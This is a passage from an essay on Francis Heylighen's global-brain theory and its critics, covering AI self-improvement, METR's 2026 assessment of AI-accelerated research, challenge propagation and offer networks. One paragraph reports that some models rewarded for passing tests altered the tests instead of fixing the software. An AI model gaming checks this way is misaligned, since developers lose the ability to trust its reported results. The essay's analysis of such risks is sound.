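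His main premise was that intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange with the world through the senses and muscles. A child learns that eggs are fragile by dropping one, and connects the word "fragile" with what it felt and saw. A closed program has only symbols that refer to other symbols. On this view, an isolated computer cannot become superhumanly intelligent, but a global network can, because it includes billions of people with eyes and hands.

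Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential, engineers can build them in, either by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent beings or by simulating its surroundings as well. This answers the claim that AI is impossible, but Chalmers accepts, for the sake of argument, that a mind needs a body and a culture.

Later systems cast doubt even on that. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within hours it was stronger than the leading chess program. This is an easy case for Heylighen because the whole game fits inside the computer. Language models are a harder case because they deal with the outside world. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without tools or access to the Internet. Models have since solved problems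 that professional mathematicians had left open.

Language models can explain jokes, diagnose illnesses from written descriptions and predict what happens to a dropped egg, as well as do mathematics, which Heylighen could argue is the subject that needs a body least. He underestimated what a stand-alone AI could do. The premise holds up better for physical skills. People have written very little that would help a robot thread a needle, and robots still need large amounts of data from real or simulated movement.

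Chalmers did not foresee the pace of AI progress either. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### Made out of other people's writing

A better defence of Heylighen is that a language model, though it has no body, learned from people who do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them. The text came from sources such as encyclopaedias, forum answers and shared computer code. Heylighen had seen such traces, left in a common medium, as the basis of the global brain. On this view, the model learned about eggs from the writing of people who had dropped them.

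The training also resembles Bollen and Heylighen's word experiment, except that a language model has billions of weights and learns from what people wrote instead of where they clicked. In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues argued in *Science* that large models are "cultural and social technologies", more like libraries or markets than like individual minds, because they give people a new way to use what others know.

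All this is right about where the models' abilities came from, but it does not follow that the intelligence is still in the network. Newton learned geometry from books and built on Kepler and Galileo, yet we credit him, not his sources, with the theory of gravitation. A better test is to disconnect a model from the network. An open model running on a powerful enough computer proves theorems about as well offline as online, though it does worse when asked for this morning's news. Some of what people now use AI for therefore depends on a live network, but the part that does not is larger than Heylighen's theory allows.

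Developers also no longer rely as exclusively on human writing. Since about 2024 they have trained models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, rewarding the attempts that succeed. A model can discover methods this way that were not in the text it was trained on. People still choose the problems and write many of the checking programs, but they do not need to know the solutions.

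If the models depend on fresh human knowledge, they are also putting its supply at risk. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, no public answer is left for others to read. The company running the chatbot may keep the conversation, in which case the knowledge moves from a shared medium into a private one.

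### Values that nobody can write down

Heylighen's second premise was that nobody can simply program values into a machine. A system that improves itself must be able to tell a better version from a worse one. People's sense of better and worse comes from evolution, their bodies and their experience of living with others, and they could not write it all down. As Chalmers understood him, a machine without such values would improve more and more slowly until it stopped improving. Chalmers called the point intriguing but thought it applied only to an AI without a rich environment.

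Developers have largely confirmed that values are too complicated to program as rules. They train a model on text in which people praise, blame and make excuses, then reward it for answers preferred by human judges or by other models following written principles. The trained model can usually explain why someone should return a lost wallet and when it might be all right to wait a day. It learned this without a life in the world, which turned out not to be necessary for understanding human values.

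An AI could understand human values without acting on them. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, even though it knew that this was not what the instruction meant. Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, objected that showing something is possible in principle proves very little about the AIs people will actually build. He argued that these will not be random picks from all possible minds, since people will make them, teach them and work with them. He thought a system of a different design could absorb human values from this contact, though he admitted it might also learn the wrong lessons.

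Today's models absorbed a great deal from people, as Goertzel expected. But some models that developers rewarded for making software pass its tests have altered the tests instead of fixing the software, which is a minor case of the problem Bostrom illustrated with the grin.

A lack of human values also does not slow self-improvement in the way Heylighen supposed. Researchers trying to make a model better at mathematics can measure progress by its score on a set of problems, without knowing what makes a life go well. This removes one of his reasons for thinking that a stand-alone AI would never get far. It is also bad for safety, because a machine's abilities can grow faster than its concern for people.

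### The square-root example

Heylighen's third premise concerned diminishing returns. He pointed out that a process that keeps working on its own output does not have to grow explosively. If you enter 100 in a calculator and keep pressing the square-root key, you get 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and the results approach 1. An AI that improves itself might level off in the same way, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

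The example shows that feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. But the sequence levels off only because he chose the square root. If each step adds 10% instead, the sequence runs 100, 110, 121 and reaches about 11,700 after fifty steps. Both processes work on their own output, and he assumes that self-improving AI resembles the one that levels off.

Levelling off would not necessarily be reassuring, either. Suppose that the numbers stand for how many times more capable each generation is than the one before. The first improvement multiplies ability by 100, the second by 10 and the third by 3.16. The factors shrink towards 1, just as Heylighen says, but the total approaches

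$$100 \times 100^{1/2} \times 100^{1/4} \times \dots = 100^2 = 10{,}000$$

A process with steeply diminishing returns can therefore still end far above the human level.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott also objected that ever smaller gains would reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as exceeding the last by at least some fixed amount, which rules out such a limit. This keeps his argument valid, but one can still doubt the premise that each generation could build the next.

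Bostrom gave a more useful way to think about it. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose an AI does all its own research, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Intelligence has a ceiling, as in Heylighen's example, only if recalcitrance rises without limit as the system approaches some fixed level. None of them could say in advance which case would apply.

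### Research at Anthropic in 2026

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the AI company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

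The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the analysis that matters most for Heylighen's premise.

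Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in the acceleration of late 2025 than they do now.

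Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her simple model, a company makes its models better by adding computing power and by finding better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the search for algorithms has to go two to three times as fast to double progress overall. That search in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and she treats the two as equally important:

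$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}$$

Going two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Cotra's square-root formula does bear on Heylighen's argument. If she is right, returns to AI labour diminish sharply, since ten times as much of it yields only about twice the progress. Progress still sped up because the supply of AI labour grew faster than the returns shrank. Her formula also has no ceiling, as a hundred times the labour would yield ten times the discoveries.

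But the tenfold figure comes from her model, not from a measurement, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that does not make people better at judging them. Thomas Kwa is more pessimistic than Cotra about bottlenecks, and notes that others at METR disagree with him. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and neither can replace the other, even instant coding can at most double their output.

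Heylighen's premise suggested that self-improvement would slow down, but over the past year it seems to have sped up. One year does not show what will happen next. An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising; if it doubles once and then holds steady, growth is still exponential, only faster. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly an observed or expected doubling of overall progress because of AI. She concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it.

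The system that is speeding up is a company in which thousands of people and many copies of a model share data centres, rather than a lone machine or the world's network. Its cognition is distributed but closed to outsiders. Anthropic said that it made the redactions to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Heylighen expected this kind of friction to disappear.

### Whom better computers help

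Heylighen's last argument was that any advance in computing would help the network as much as the single machine. People could connect a faster chip or a cleverer program to the Internet, and the network would then have everything the machine had, as well as all the people.

The claim that superintelligence will be a network is trivially true if "network" includes everybody and everything. A world with one superintelligent machine and eight billion people who contribute nothing to its thinking would then count as a superintelligent network. The claim has content only if the people contribute something without making the machine wait too long. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a program can do each in a minute. The program alone needs 10 minutes, but if a person does one of the steps and takes an hour, the job takes 69. If computers become nine times as fast, the program alone needs just over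 one minute, while the job with the person still takes 61.

In 1993 Vinge suggested that chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers, to see whether they would do better than either alone. For a while the teams did better. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computers to help them. Since then, advances in computing have improved the programs so much that in a normal game a human partner can add almost nothing and can easily spoil a good move.

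People will probably keep contributing more to problems like planning a town park than to chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. The people who will use the park have much of the knowledge the town needs, including what they want, which some of them only find out by arguing about it.

Bostrom took networks more seriously than the contrast with Heylighen might suggest. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, which is close to Vinge's strong superhumanity. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today across many general fields.

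He imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population to show that a collective superintelligence could exist. If one person in ten billion has Newton's or Einstein's ability, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once, and new ideas would appear very quickly. Collectives do best on problems that divide into parts people can work on and check separately, such as designing a spacecraft. They do worse when one mind has to hold the whole problem. The example also relies on a population that Earth will never have, so it supports the possibility of a collective superintelligence more than Heylighen's forecast of one.

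Bostrom also listed better networks and organizations among the paths to superintelligence. He thought they might lead to a weak form of it in the long run, but would more likely help by making humanity better at solving problems, including the problem of building AI. He found one version of the idea that the Internet might "wake up" conceivable, in which programmers improve search, data formats and software agents over many years until only one ingredient is missing, and the web becomes superintelligent when someone adds it. But that ingredient would be AI, so on his account this path merges with the one that Heylighen rejected. Later proposals for a "patchwork AGI" made of many limited AI agents also combine the two paths.

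Events since 2014 fit Bostrom's account fairly well. The Internet supplied the text, the programmers who shared their code, and the customers whose money paid for the chips. The network made AI possible sooner, and much of the resulting intelligence ran in a few companies' data centres.

### Return to Eden

Heylighen set out his forecast most fully in his 2013 paper "Return to Eden?". He thought the global brain's abilities would so far exceed ours that the traditional attributes of God, taken in a practical sense, described them best. He defined omniscience as knowing everything needed to solve our problems, omnipresence as being available anywhere at any time, omnipotence as being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost, and omnibenevolence as aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He expected all four within the next few decades, and with them a return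 to the peace and plenty that people supposedly enjoyed before civilization.

Just over one of those decades has passed. Omnipresence is well on the way, since anyone with a phone and a signal can ask an AI a question at any hour. Answers have become very cheap, but houses and nursing care have not, because a house needs land and materials and a frail person needs someone to be there. Software can lower some of these costs, but it can't create more land in central London.

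He also named dangers along the way, and some look more realistic now than they did in 2013. He feared cascading failures, a conservative backlash against rapid change, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and the loss of human abilities through a passive way of life. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found at least one bowel growth in 28% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI to help with detection, and in 22% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

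The fourth attribute is the hardest to justify. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen offers his scenario as a counterweight to "gloom-and-doom predictions", including those about superintelligent robots. He is optimistic because he expects people and devices to self-organize, strengthening useful connections and so working together with less and less conflict. But this process would also strengthen connections that benefit the two parties they link and harm a third, as when a factory and its customers agree on a low price and the factory dumps its waste in someone else's river.

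A network of people has one advantage over the machine that Bostrom feared, because its members already care about human lives, starting with their own. This advantage shrinks as machines take over more of the thinking. Goertzel, who was more hopeful than Bostrom, thought future superintelligences might fuse into a "distributed mind-network". He suggested that such a network might have little interest in protecting itself or collecting resources, but admitted that nobody could foresee what would motivate it.

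Goertzel complained that Bostrom's arguments showed only that a disaster was possible, while the book's tone suggested that it was likely. He pointed out that the book has a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome but none on whether utopia is. "Return to Eden?" could be that missing chapter, but it has the same fault, because Heylighen shows that a network could be kind to its members and then predicts that it will be.

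## The future information society as a distributed cognitive system, 2012 to 2017

The forecast in "Return to Eden?" needs an account of how billions of people and machines could think together. Heylighen sketched one in *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, a seminar he gave in Brussels in November 2011, and announced that he would soon have an institute to develop it. Over the next six years, he and his colleagues worked out a theory of how problems travel through a society, and then designed an economy that could run without money.

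### The Global Brain Institute

The institute opened at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2012, with Heylighen as director. The Internet investor Yuri Milner funded it through his foundation. (Milner's firm had bought a stake in Facebook in 2009, and Heylighen later listed Facebook among the middlemen that a better network would make unnecessary.)

The institute had four aims, according to *Wiring the global brain*: to develop a theory of the global brain, to build a mathematical model and simulate it, to survey the technologies that might bring a global brain about, and to find out how these developments affect things like education, democracy, peace and well-being. According to CLEA, the institute's members published working papers, wrote simulation software and organized a conference in Vienna in 2015. In 2017 Heylighen and the social scientist Marta Lenartowicz edited a special issue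 of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* on the global brain.

### Passing on what is left

Heylighen called his theory challenge propagation. A *challenge* is anything that prompts an agent to act. It can be a problem, such as a leaking roof, or an opportunity, such as a glut of apples. The agent can be a person, an organization or a machine. Most agents can deal with only part of a challenge, so they do what they can and pass the rest on to others with different skills. This continues until what remains is no longer worth anyone's effort.

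*Challenge Propagation* (2014) presents the theory as an extension of spreading activation, with which Heylighen and Bollen had wanted to make the web think. Activation is only a number that passes from one word to the next, whereas a challenge has content, and each agent changes it before passing it on.

The formal version comes from a working paper by Heylighen, Busseniers, Veitas, Vidal and Weinbaum. Weinbaum also wrote a paper of his own on propagation as a framework for "scalable cognition". Heylighen, in *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, describes the situation an agent is in by a list of numbers, the vector **s**, and the situation the agent wants by another vector, **n**. The challenge is the difference:

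$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{n}$$

In a simple version, each agent removes a certain fraction of each component of **c**, and the total it removes is the benefit. Suppose a school has flooded and the goal is to have no water in the cellar, no damaged wiring and no lost lessons. All the target numbers are then zero.

| | Water | Wiring | Lost lessons | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 6 | 4 | |
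| After the caretaker | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| After the electrician | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| After the head teacher | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Together they reduce the challenge from 18 to 4, though none of them removes more than 6.

The caretaker also has to know whom to call. In the model, links between agents have weights, and a link grows stronger when the agent at the receiving end benefits from what comes along it. One simple rule, with a gradual decay so that old links can fade, is

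$$w_{ij} \leftarrow 0.9\,w_{ij} + 0.1\,b_j$$

where b is the benefit to agent j. Suppose the caretaker has links of 0.5 to the electrician and 0.5 to a cousin who claims to know about wiring, and tries both. The electrician's benefit of 5 raises that link to 0.95, while the link to the cousin, who achieves nothing, falls to 0.45. If the caretaker chooses in proportion to the weights, the electrician's chance of getting the next call rises from 50% to 68%. Challenges can also travel without such links, through stigmergy, as when someone reports a fault on a public list and a stranger repairs it.

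Heylighen compares this process to thinking because reasoning also proceeds in steps. A person who sees a tiger recognizes a predator, infers danger and runs. In a society, different people can supply the steps. A school nurse notices a rash, a doctor recognizes measles, and a health officer knows that an outbreak in a school calls for vaccination. No one person needs to know all three things, which is why it matters who knows whom. This is a fair description of distributed cognition.

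The theory explains less well why people do the work. In the model, an agent gains whatever benefit it extracts from a challenge, so the electrician gains 5 by repairing the school's wiring. A real electrician gains nothing from the repair unless somebody pays him or he has a child at the school. The model avoids much of the free-rider problem by assuming that each agent receives the benefit of its own work.

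The learning rule also undervalues intermediaries. A receptionist may be unable to solve your problem but always know who can. Under the rule above, she extracts no benefit, so your link to her would weaken. A fuller rule could share the credit along the chain, or strengthen a direct link from you to the person who solved the problem, as the transitivity rule did for web pages. The direct link helps only if your next problem needs the same person.

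Cliff Joslyn, Turchin's co-author on metasystem transitions, argued in *Modeling Global Control Systems* (2014) that if anything distinguishes an organism from a society, it is a coherent control relation between the whole and its environment. In challenge propagation, however, every need belongs to an agent. People's needs can conflict, as when a farmer wants rain on the day of a neighbour's wedding, and the model can add up their benefits without giving the society as a whole a goal. The model could therefore show that a society solves many problems without showing that it is one mind.

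### What the simulations tested

The institute turned the theory into software. *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB* (Busseniers, 2013) described a program with several "styles" of processing challenges, sending them and updating the network. Busseniers varied settings such as the learning rate of links and the share of challenges agents send on, and looked mainly at how much the network's distributed intelligence increased. Later that year, *ChallProp* (Veitas, 2013) presented an open-source framework for larger experiments of the same kind.

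*Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (Busseniers, 2014) gives detailed results for a related model, using three networks of 121 agents each. In the hierarchical network, small clusters combined into larger ones under a leader, and the top leader had a link to every other agent. In the second network, a few agents had many links, but the clusters were not ranked in this way. The third had random links.

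Each agent needed certain products and turned whatever it consumed into waste that its neighbours might need, as species do in an ecosystem. At each step it tried ten random changes to its needs and kept the best one. In one version agents always had waste to offer, and in the other they could make it only from products they had received, so one agent's success spread to the next. The table shows how much the agents' scores rose during a run.

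| | Hierarchical | Few hubs, no hierarchy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, success does not spread | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Average gain, success spreads | 10.5 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Standard deviation, success spreads | 16.6 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

The gains were much larger when success could spread, as the theory predicts. But the hierarchical network did best, which fits poorly with a theory of intelligence in which no part is in charge. This result agrees with the old card experiments, in which groups with a hub did best. The hierarchical network was also by far the most unequal, and it was fragile. It withstood 67 random removals of agents but broke apart at the sixth step when Busseniers removed the best-connected agents first. Busseniers suggests that civil wars may likewise follow the fall of a leader because only the leader held the clans together.

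I would not put much weight on the ranking, though, because of how the model keeps score.

An agent scores a point for every neighbour who supplies a product it needs, so a leader with 120 neighbours can score many times for the same product. Busseniers proposed counting each product only once in later versions. Agents can also improve their scores by changing what they need. This is reasonable for species finding a niche, but people cannot change some needs, such as a need for insulin. The links between agents are fixed, so the model does not test whether a network becomes more intelligent by learning whom to ask.

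### Trading in a circle

In Ben Goertzel's *offer networks*, people do something for others to get something back, a motive that challenge propagation lacks. Heylighen combined the two ideas in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*. He now recognized that market demand leaves out the desires of people without money. An offer network would match offers with needs directly.

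The obvious model is barter, which usually fails because two people rarely want exactly what the other has. Goertzel's solution is to look for longer loops. Suppose three people join:

| | Offers | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Spanish lessons | A bicycle repair |
| Ben | A bicycle repair | An evening's babysitting |
| Chloe | An evening's babysitting | Spanish lessons |

No two of them can trade. Ana wants Ben's repair, but Ben has no use for Spanish, and the other two pairs have the same problem. The network stores each person's terms as a rule, in which A → B means "if I receive A, I will provide B". Chloe's rule is lessons → babysitting, Ben's is babysitting → repair, and Ana's is repair → lessons. A program finds a loop by following these rules from lessons to babysitting to repair and back to lessons. Ana then teaches Chloe, Chloe looks after Ben's children, and Ben repairs Ana's bicycle.

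The program can also break a request into parts. In Heylighen's example, someone wants live piano music at a party. The program works backwards to a pianist, a piano and a truck to move it, then looks for guests or neighbours who could provide each. It can also work forwards from an offer. Heylighen would enter waste as a free offer, so the program could match a winemaker's grape seeds with someone who presses oil from them.

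He expected one universal protocol to replace the separate platforms for rides, rooms and odd jobs, much as the Internet's protocols replaced the incompatible networks of the 1980s. Someone could then earn a ride by lending out a room. Heylighen's *The offer network protocol* (2016) set out mathematical foundations and a roadmap for building it.

### Matching billions of people

Heylighen points out that matching becomes easier as more people join. This depends on how particular they are. If n people each offer one thing and want one thing, chosen at random from m kinds, the expected number of possible loops of k people is roughly

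$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^k$$

With 1,000 people and 100 kinds of goods, there are about 50 possible two-way swaps, 333 three-way loops and 2,500 four-way loops. With 10,000 kinds of goods, there is almost certainly no loop of any length. A request for "a bicycle repair" is easy to match, but a request for "a repair to a 1970s Dutch bicycle on Tuesday, near the station" may need a very large network.

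Different loops may also need the same people. If loops can be any length, a computer can find the set that serves the most people fairly quickly. If loops are limited to three people, no known method is fast in every large case. Requests with several parts, like the piano, make the problem harder.

People have good reason to want short loops. If each person keeps a promise 95% of the time, a loop of three succeeds 86% of the time and a loop of ten only 60%. Money avoids this problem, because once Ana has paid Ben for the repair, it doesn't matter to him whether Chloe turns up.

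Kidney exchanges show the promise of the idea and its limits. Many people would give a kidney to a sick relative but have the wrong blood type, so hospitals use matching programs to find loops of donors and patients in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. The loops rarely include more than a few pairs, because surgeons usually operate on everyone at once in case a donor backs out after his own relative has received a kidney. A donor who asks for nothing in return can start a much longer chain, because each pair can then receive a kidney before giving one, and no pair loses a kidney for nothing if someone withdraws. One such chain in the United States led to 30 transplants in 2011.

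This supports Heylighen's proposal to add a surplus of gifts to the network so it would not depend on exact loops. He expected the gifts to come from altruism, information that people can copy for free, and automation. But kidney exchanges deal in one kind of good, and doctors check every match.

Heylighen relied on reputation to deal with free riders. In a small community, people know who gives and who only takes, and they stop helping those who abuse the system. He wanted software to do this worldwide by combining people's ratings of one another and weighting each rating by the rater's own reputation, much as PageRank weights links. Praise from untrusted accounts would then count for little, which would give some protection against fraud.

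Such a reputation looks a lot like money, which Heylighen objects to because it reduces many values to one number and because the rich get richer. A global reputation is also one number, people with more of it would get more of what they ask for, and their opinions of others would count for more. Unlike with money, nobody can inherit it, and Heylighen says that children and the sick should not lose it when they can't give. But an unpopular person can still spend money in most shops, whereas the whole network might stop serving a person with a bad reputation.

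Heylighen also thought an offer network would need an unambiguous language with categories for everything anyone might want. Language models have since made this much less of an obstacle, because they can usually match "someone to watch the kids on Friday" with "evening babysitting". But they cannot settle disputes over what a category should include, such as whether homeopathy is medical care. Such a dispute would affect Heylighen's proposed "universal basic offer", which covered food, shelter, medical care and education, with tighter conditions on alcohol, fashion and jewellery.

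### The special issue of 2017

Heylighen and Lenartowicz introduced the special issue with an optimistic case. They described the common dystopian ideas about the global brain as misconceptions and hoped that offer networks would lay the foundation for a more sustainable society. Several of the papers that followed were less reassuring, including one by Lenartowicz herself. (The issue also contained Cadell Last's paper on a global commons.)

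The global brain is usually described as consisting of people and technology. Lenartowicz (2017), in *Creatures of the semiosphere*, adds social systems such as states and firms, a "problematic third party" with its own ends. She draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that social systems consist of communications rather than people. The *semiosphere* is the world of signs and language in which these systems exist.

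A tobacco company, for example, can keep pursuing a goal that hardly anyone involved would choose, even though it acts only through people. Its founders are long dead, and many of its employees would be unhappy if their children smoked. If the chief executive decided to stop selling cigarettes, the board would probably appoint another. Many shareholders hold their shares through pension funds and don't know that they own part of a tobacco company, so it is hard to say that the goal is really theirs, even though they want dividends.

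This is a serious problem for challenge propagation, in which both people and organizations are agents. If a link grows stronger whenever the receiver benefits, the links that bring a firm profit will strengthen along with those that bring people health or companionship. The network could become very good at meeting the needs of its agents, many of which could be firms.

Forrest Rosenblum's *Power and politics* considers another threat to the global brain. In Heylighen's model, a link weakens when it doesn't help the people who use it, but a government may cut a link because it does help them, for example to organize a protest. The digital-rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate Internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Offer networks would be open to the same kind of interference, since whoever controlled the matching program or the reputation scores could decide who got what.

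Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum questioned whether a global brain should have a single outlook. In *A World of Views* (2014), they imagine a society of people, machines and organizations that hold many different worldviews. They want these worldviews to be modular, so that someone can, for example, change their mind about diet without giving up their religion, and open, meaning able to deal with rival views. They propose replacing nation states with temporary coalitions, like those behind open-source software, that people join or leave according to their interest. Their paper in the special issue, *Living Cognitive Society* (2016), applies these ideas to the Internet and ends with distributed governance as a subject for further research.

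Their main argument is that technology makes society fragile by letting people change the world faster than they can understand it, so that their plans increasingly rest on bad models. A society that responds by protecting its weak points may make them weaker, as a patient weakens an injured leg by favouring it long after it has healed. Diversity helps because a mistake in one worldview need not be shared by the others. In the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, by contrast, millions of computers had the same fault because they ran the same program.

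Voluntary coalitions work well for software, since people who dislike a project can copy the code and start another. They work less well for a river that two towns share, because both towns must keep using the same river even when they disagree. Veitas and Weinbaum rely on a future of abundance, in which people need not compete for limited resources. Abundance would remove many conflicts, but not those over places or over what children should learn.

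Their vision also fits poorly with Heylighen's. An offer network works best when everyone uses the same protocol, categories and measure of reputation, but a world of many views must let people reject all three. A partial compromise may be possible, as on the Internet, where people with very different views use the same rules for moving data. But those rules work regardless of what the data mean, while a system that matches needs and rates behaviour depends on judgements about what people need and which behaviour is good.

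### After 2017

Later work drew more on offer networks than on the simulations of challenge propagation. *Chapter 3 Computational framework*, from SingularityNET, the AI company Goertzel founded, describes a way to simulate offer networks but lists open problems in implementing them. It also uses Veitas and Weinbaum's concept of "open-ended intelligence", in which agents take shape through their interactions instead of starting with fixed goals. This addresses a limitation of the Brussels model, which gave every agent its needs in advance.

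NuNet, a project involving Goertzel, applies matching to a much narrower market. It connects people who need computing power with people who have spare machines, and pays the owners in cryptocurrency, so it drops the part of the idea that was supposed to replace money. India has come closer to a universal protocol. Its government-backed Open Network for Digital Commerce, which started in 2022, lets a buyer on one app order from a seller on another, but the buyer pays in rupees. Heylighen allowed several decades for offer networks to mature and expected money to coexist with them in the meantime, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. Still, the large platforms he expected a common protocol to absorb remain separate and profitable.

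Heylighen moved towards more general questions. In *Mind outside Brain* (2018), he and Beigi sought a philosophical foundation for distributed cognition that does not separate mind from matter. In 2021 he discussed the global brain with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson in *Glimpsing the Global Brain*. In 2023 he and Busseniers published a model of living systems as networks of reactions that keep one another going. He had earlier hoped that this formalism would help an offer network recycle everything it used.

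In 2024 Heylighen's research centre merged with another at the university, and he became research director of the combined group, according to CLEA's *Latest events*. On his profile there, he still writes that humanity is undergoing a metasystem transition towards a global brain. His colleague Clément Vidal has returned to Teilhard's older word, "noosphere". According to CLEA, Vidal presented the noosphere as the brain of a global superorganism in a talk for the Human Energy project.

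The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network, and warns that AI services from different companies might organize themselves into "megasystems" that nobody understands. Methods for making a single AI system safe might then miss dangers that arise only when systems combine. Heylighen had counted on the same kind of self-organization to make the global brain serve people's needs.

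## Cadell Last's distributed singularity, 2014 to 2020

Heylighen expected a global brain to emerge mostly through self-organization. Cadell Last, a researcher at the Brussels institute with a background in anthropology, came to think this view left out politics. He argued in 2017 that connections between people multiply by themselves but global institutions do not, and that people will have to decide what those institutions should look like.

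In 2014 Last was running a crowdfunding campaign for research on human evolution that might help people chart possible futures, according to Social Science Space's *What is the "Global Brain"?* (2014). The next year he published a theory describing three earlier leaps in the size of human societies and predicting a fourth, which he later called a distributed singularity.

### Three fuels and three media

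Turchin's metasystem transitions run from single cells to human culture, but Last complained that hardly anyone had worked out the human ones in detail. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* he identifies three human transitions. In each, people gained control of a new energy source, and a new information medium let them organize larger groups around it.

The first source was meat. By Last's figures, it makes up about 5% of the diet of great apes and about 65% of the diet of modern hunter-gatherers. Hunting large animals takes planning and know-how, which our ancestors could share once they had language. The second source was farming. The earliest written records are mostly lists for administration and taxes, and Last argues that large farming networks could not have produced a reliable surplus without such records. The third source was coal, followed by oil and gas. Printing spread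 the technical knowledge needed to use these fuels, and the fuels freed more people to read and study.

| Level of organization | Energy source | Medium | People in one group | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunting | Language | 100–250 | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | From 1,000–10,000 up to 10–100 million | Thousands of years |
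| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Up to 1–1.5 billion | Centuries |
| Global system (forecast) | Solar and other renewables | Internet | 8–12 billion | Possibly before 2050 |

Each new level also covers more territory and takes less time to spread, which Last calls the compression of space and time. He expects the fourth level to leave few restrictions on travel and communication anywhere.

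Group size grows less regularly than the table suggests. The upper limit rises fivefold from the largest ape groups, of about 50, to tribes, then 400,000-fold from tribes to empires, and only 15-fold from empires to nation-states. Even the 15-fold rise overstates the effect of fossil fuels, because Qing China already had more than 400 million people in 1850, nearly all of whom depended on farming. The last row is only an estimate of the future population.

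### Energy under control

Last did not think that more information would bring about a transition by itself. The P2P Foundation, which runs an online archive on shared resources, reproduces his argument in P2P Foundation's *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*, an excerpt from a second paper of 2015. The standard measure of information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, depends on how unpredictable a message is. A page of random letters therefore scores higher than a granary's accounts of the same length, though no tax collector could use it. Last prefers a measure from the biologist Peter Corning, called control information:

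$$I_C = \frac{A_U}{A_I}$$

Here A_U is the energy available to a system, and A_I is the energy it uses to get and control that supply. Suppose a kingdom uses 20 units on canals, granaries and officials and gets 100 units from its fields, for a score of 5. If better records reduce the 20 units to 10, the score rises to 10.

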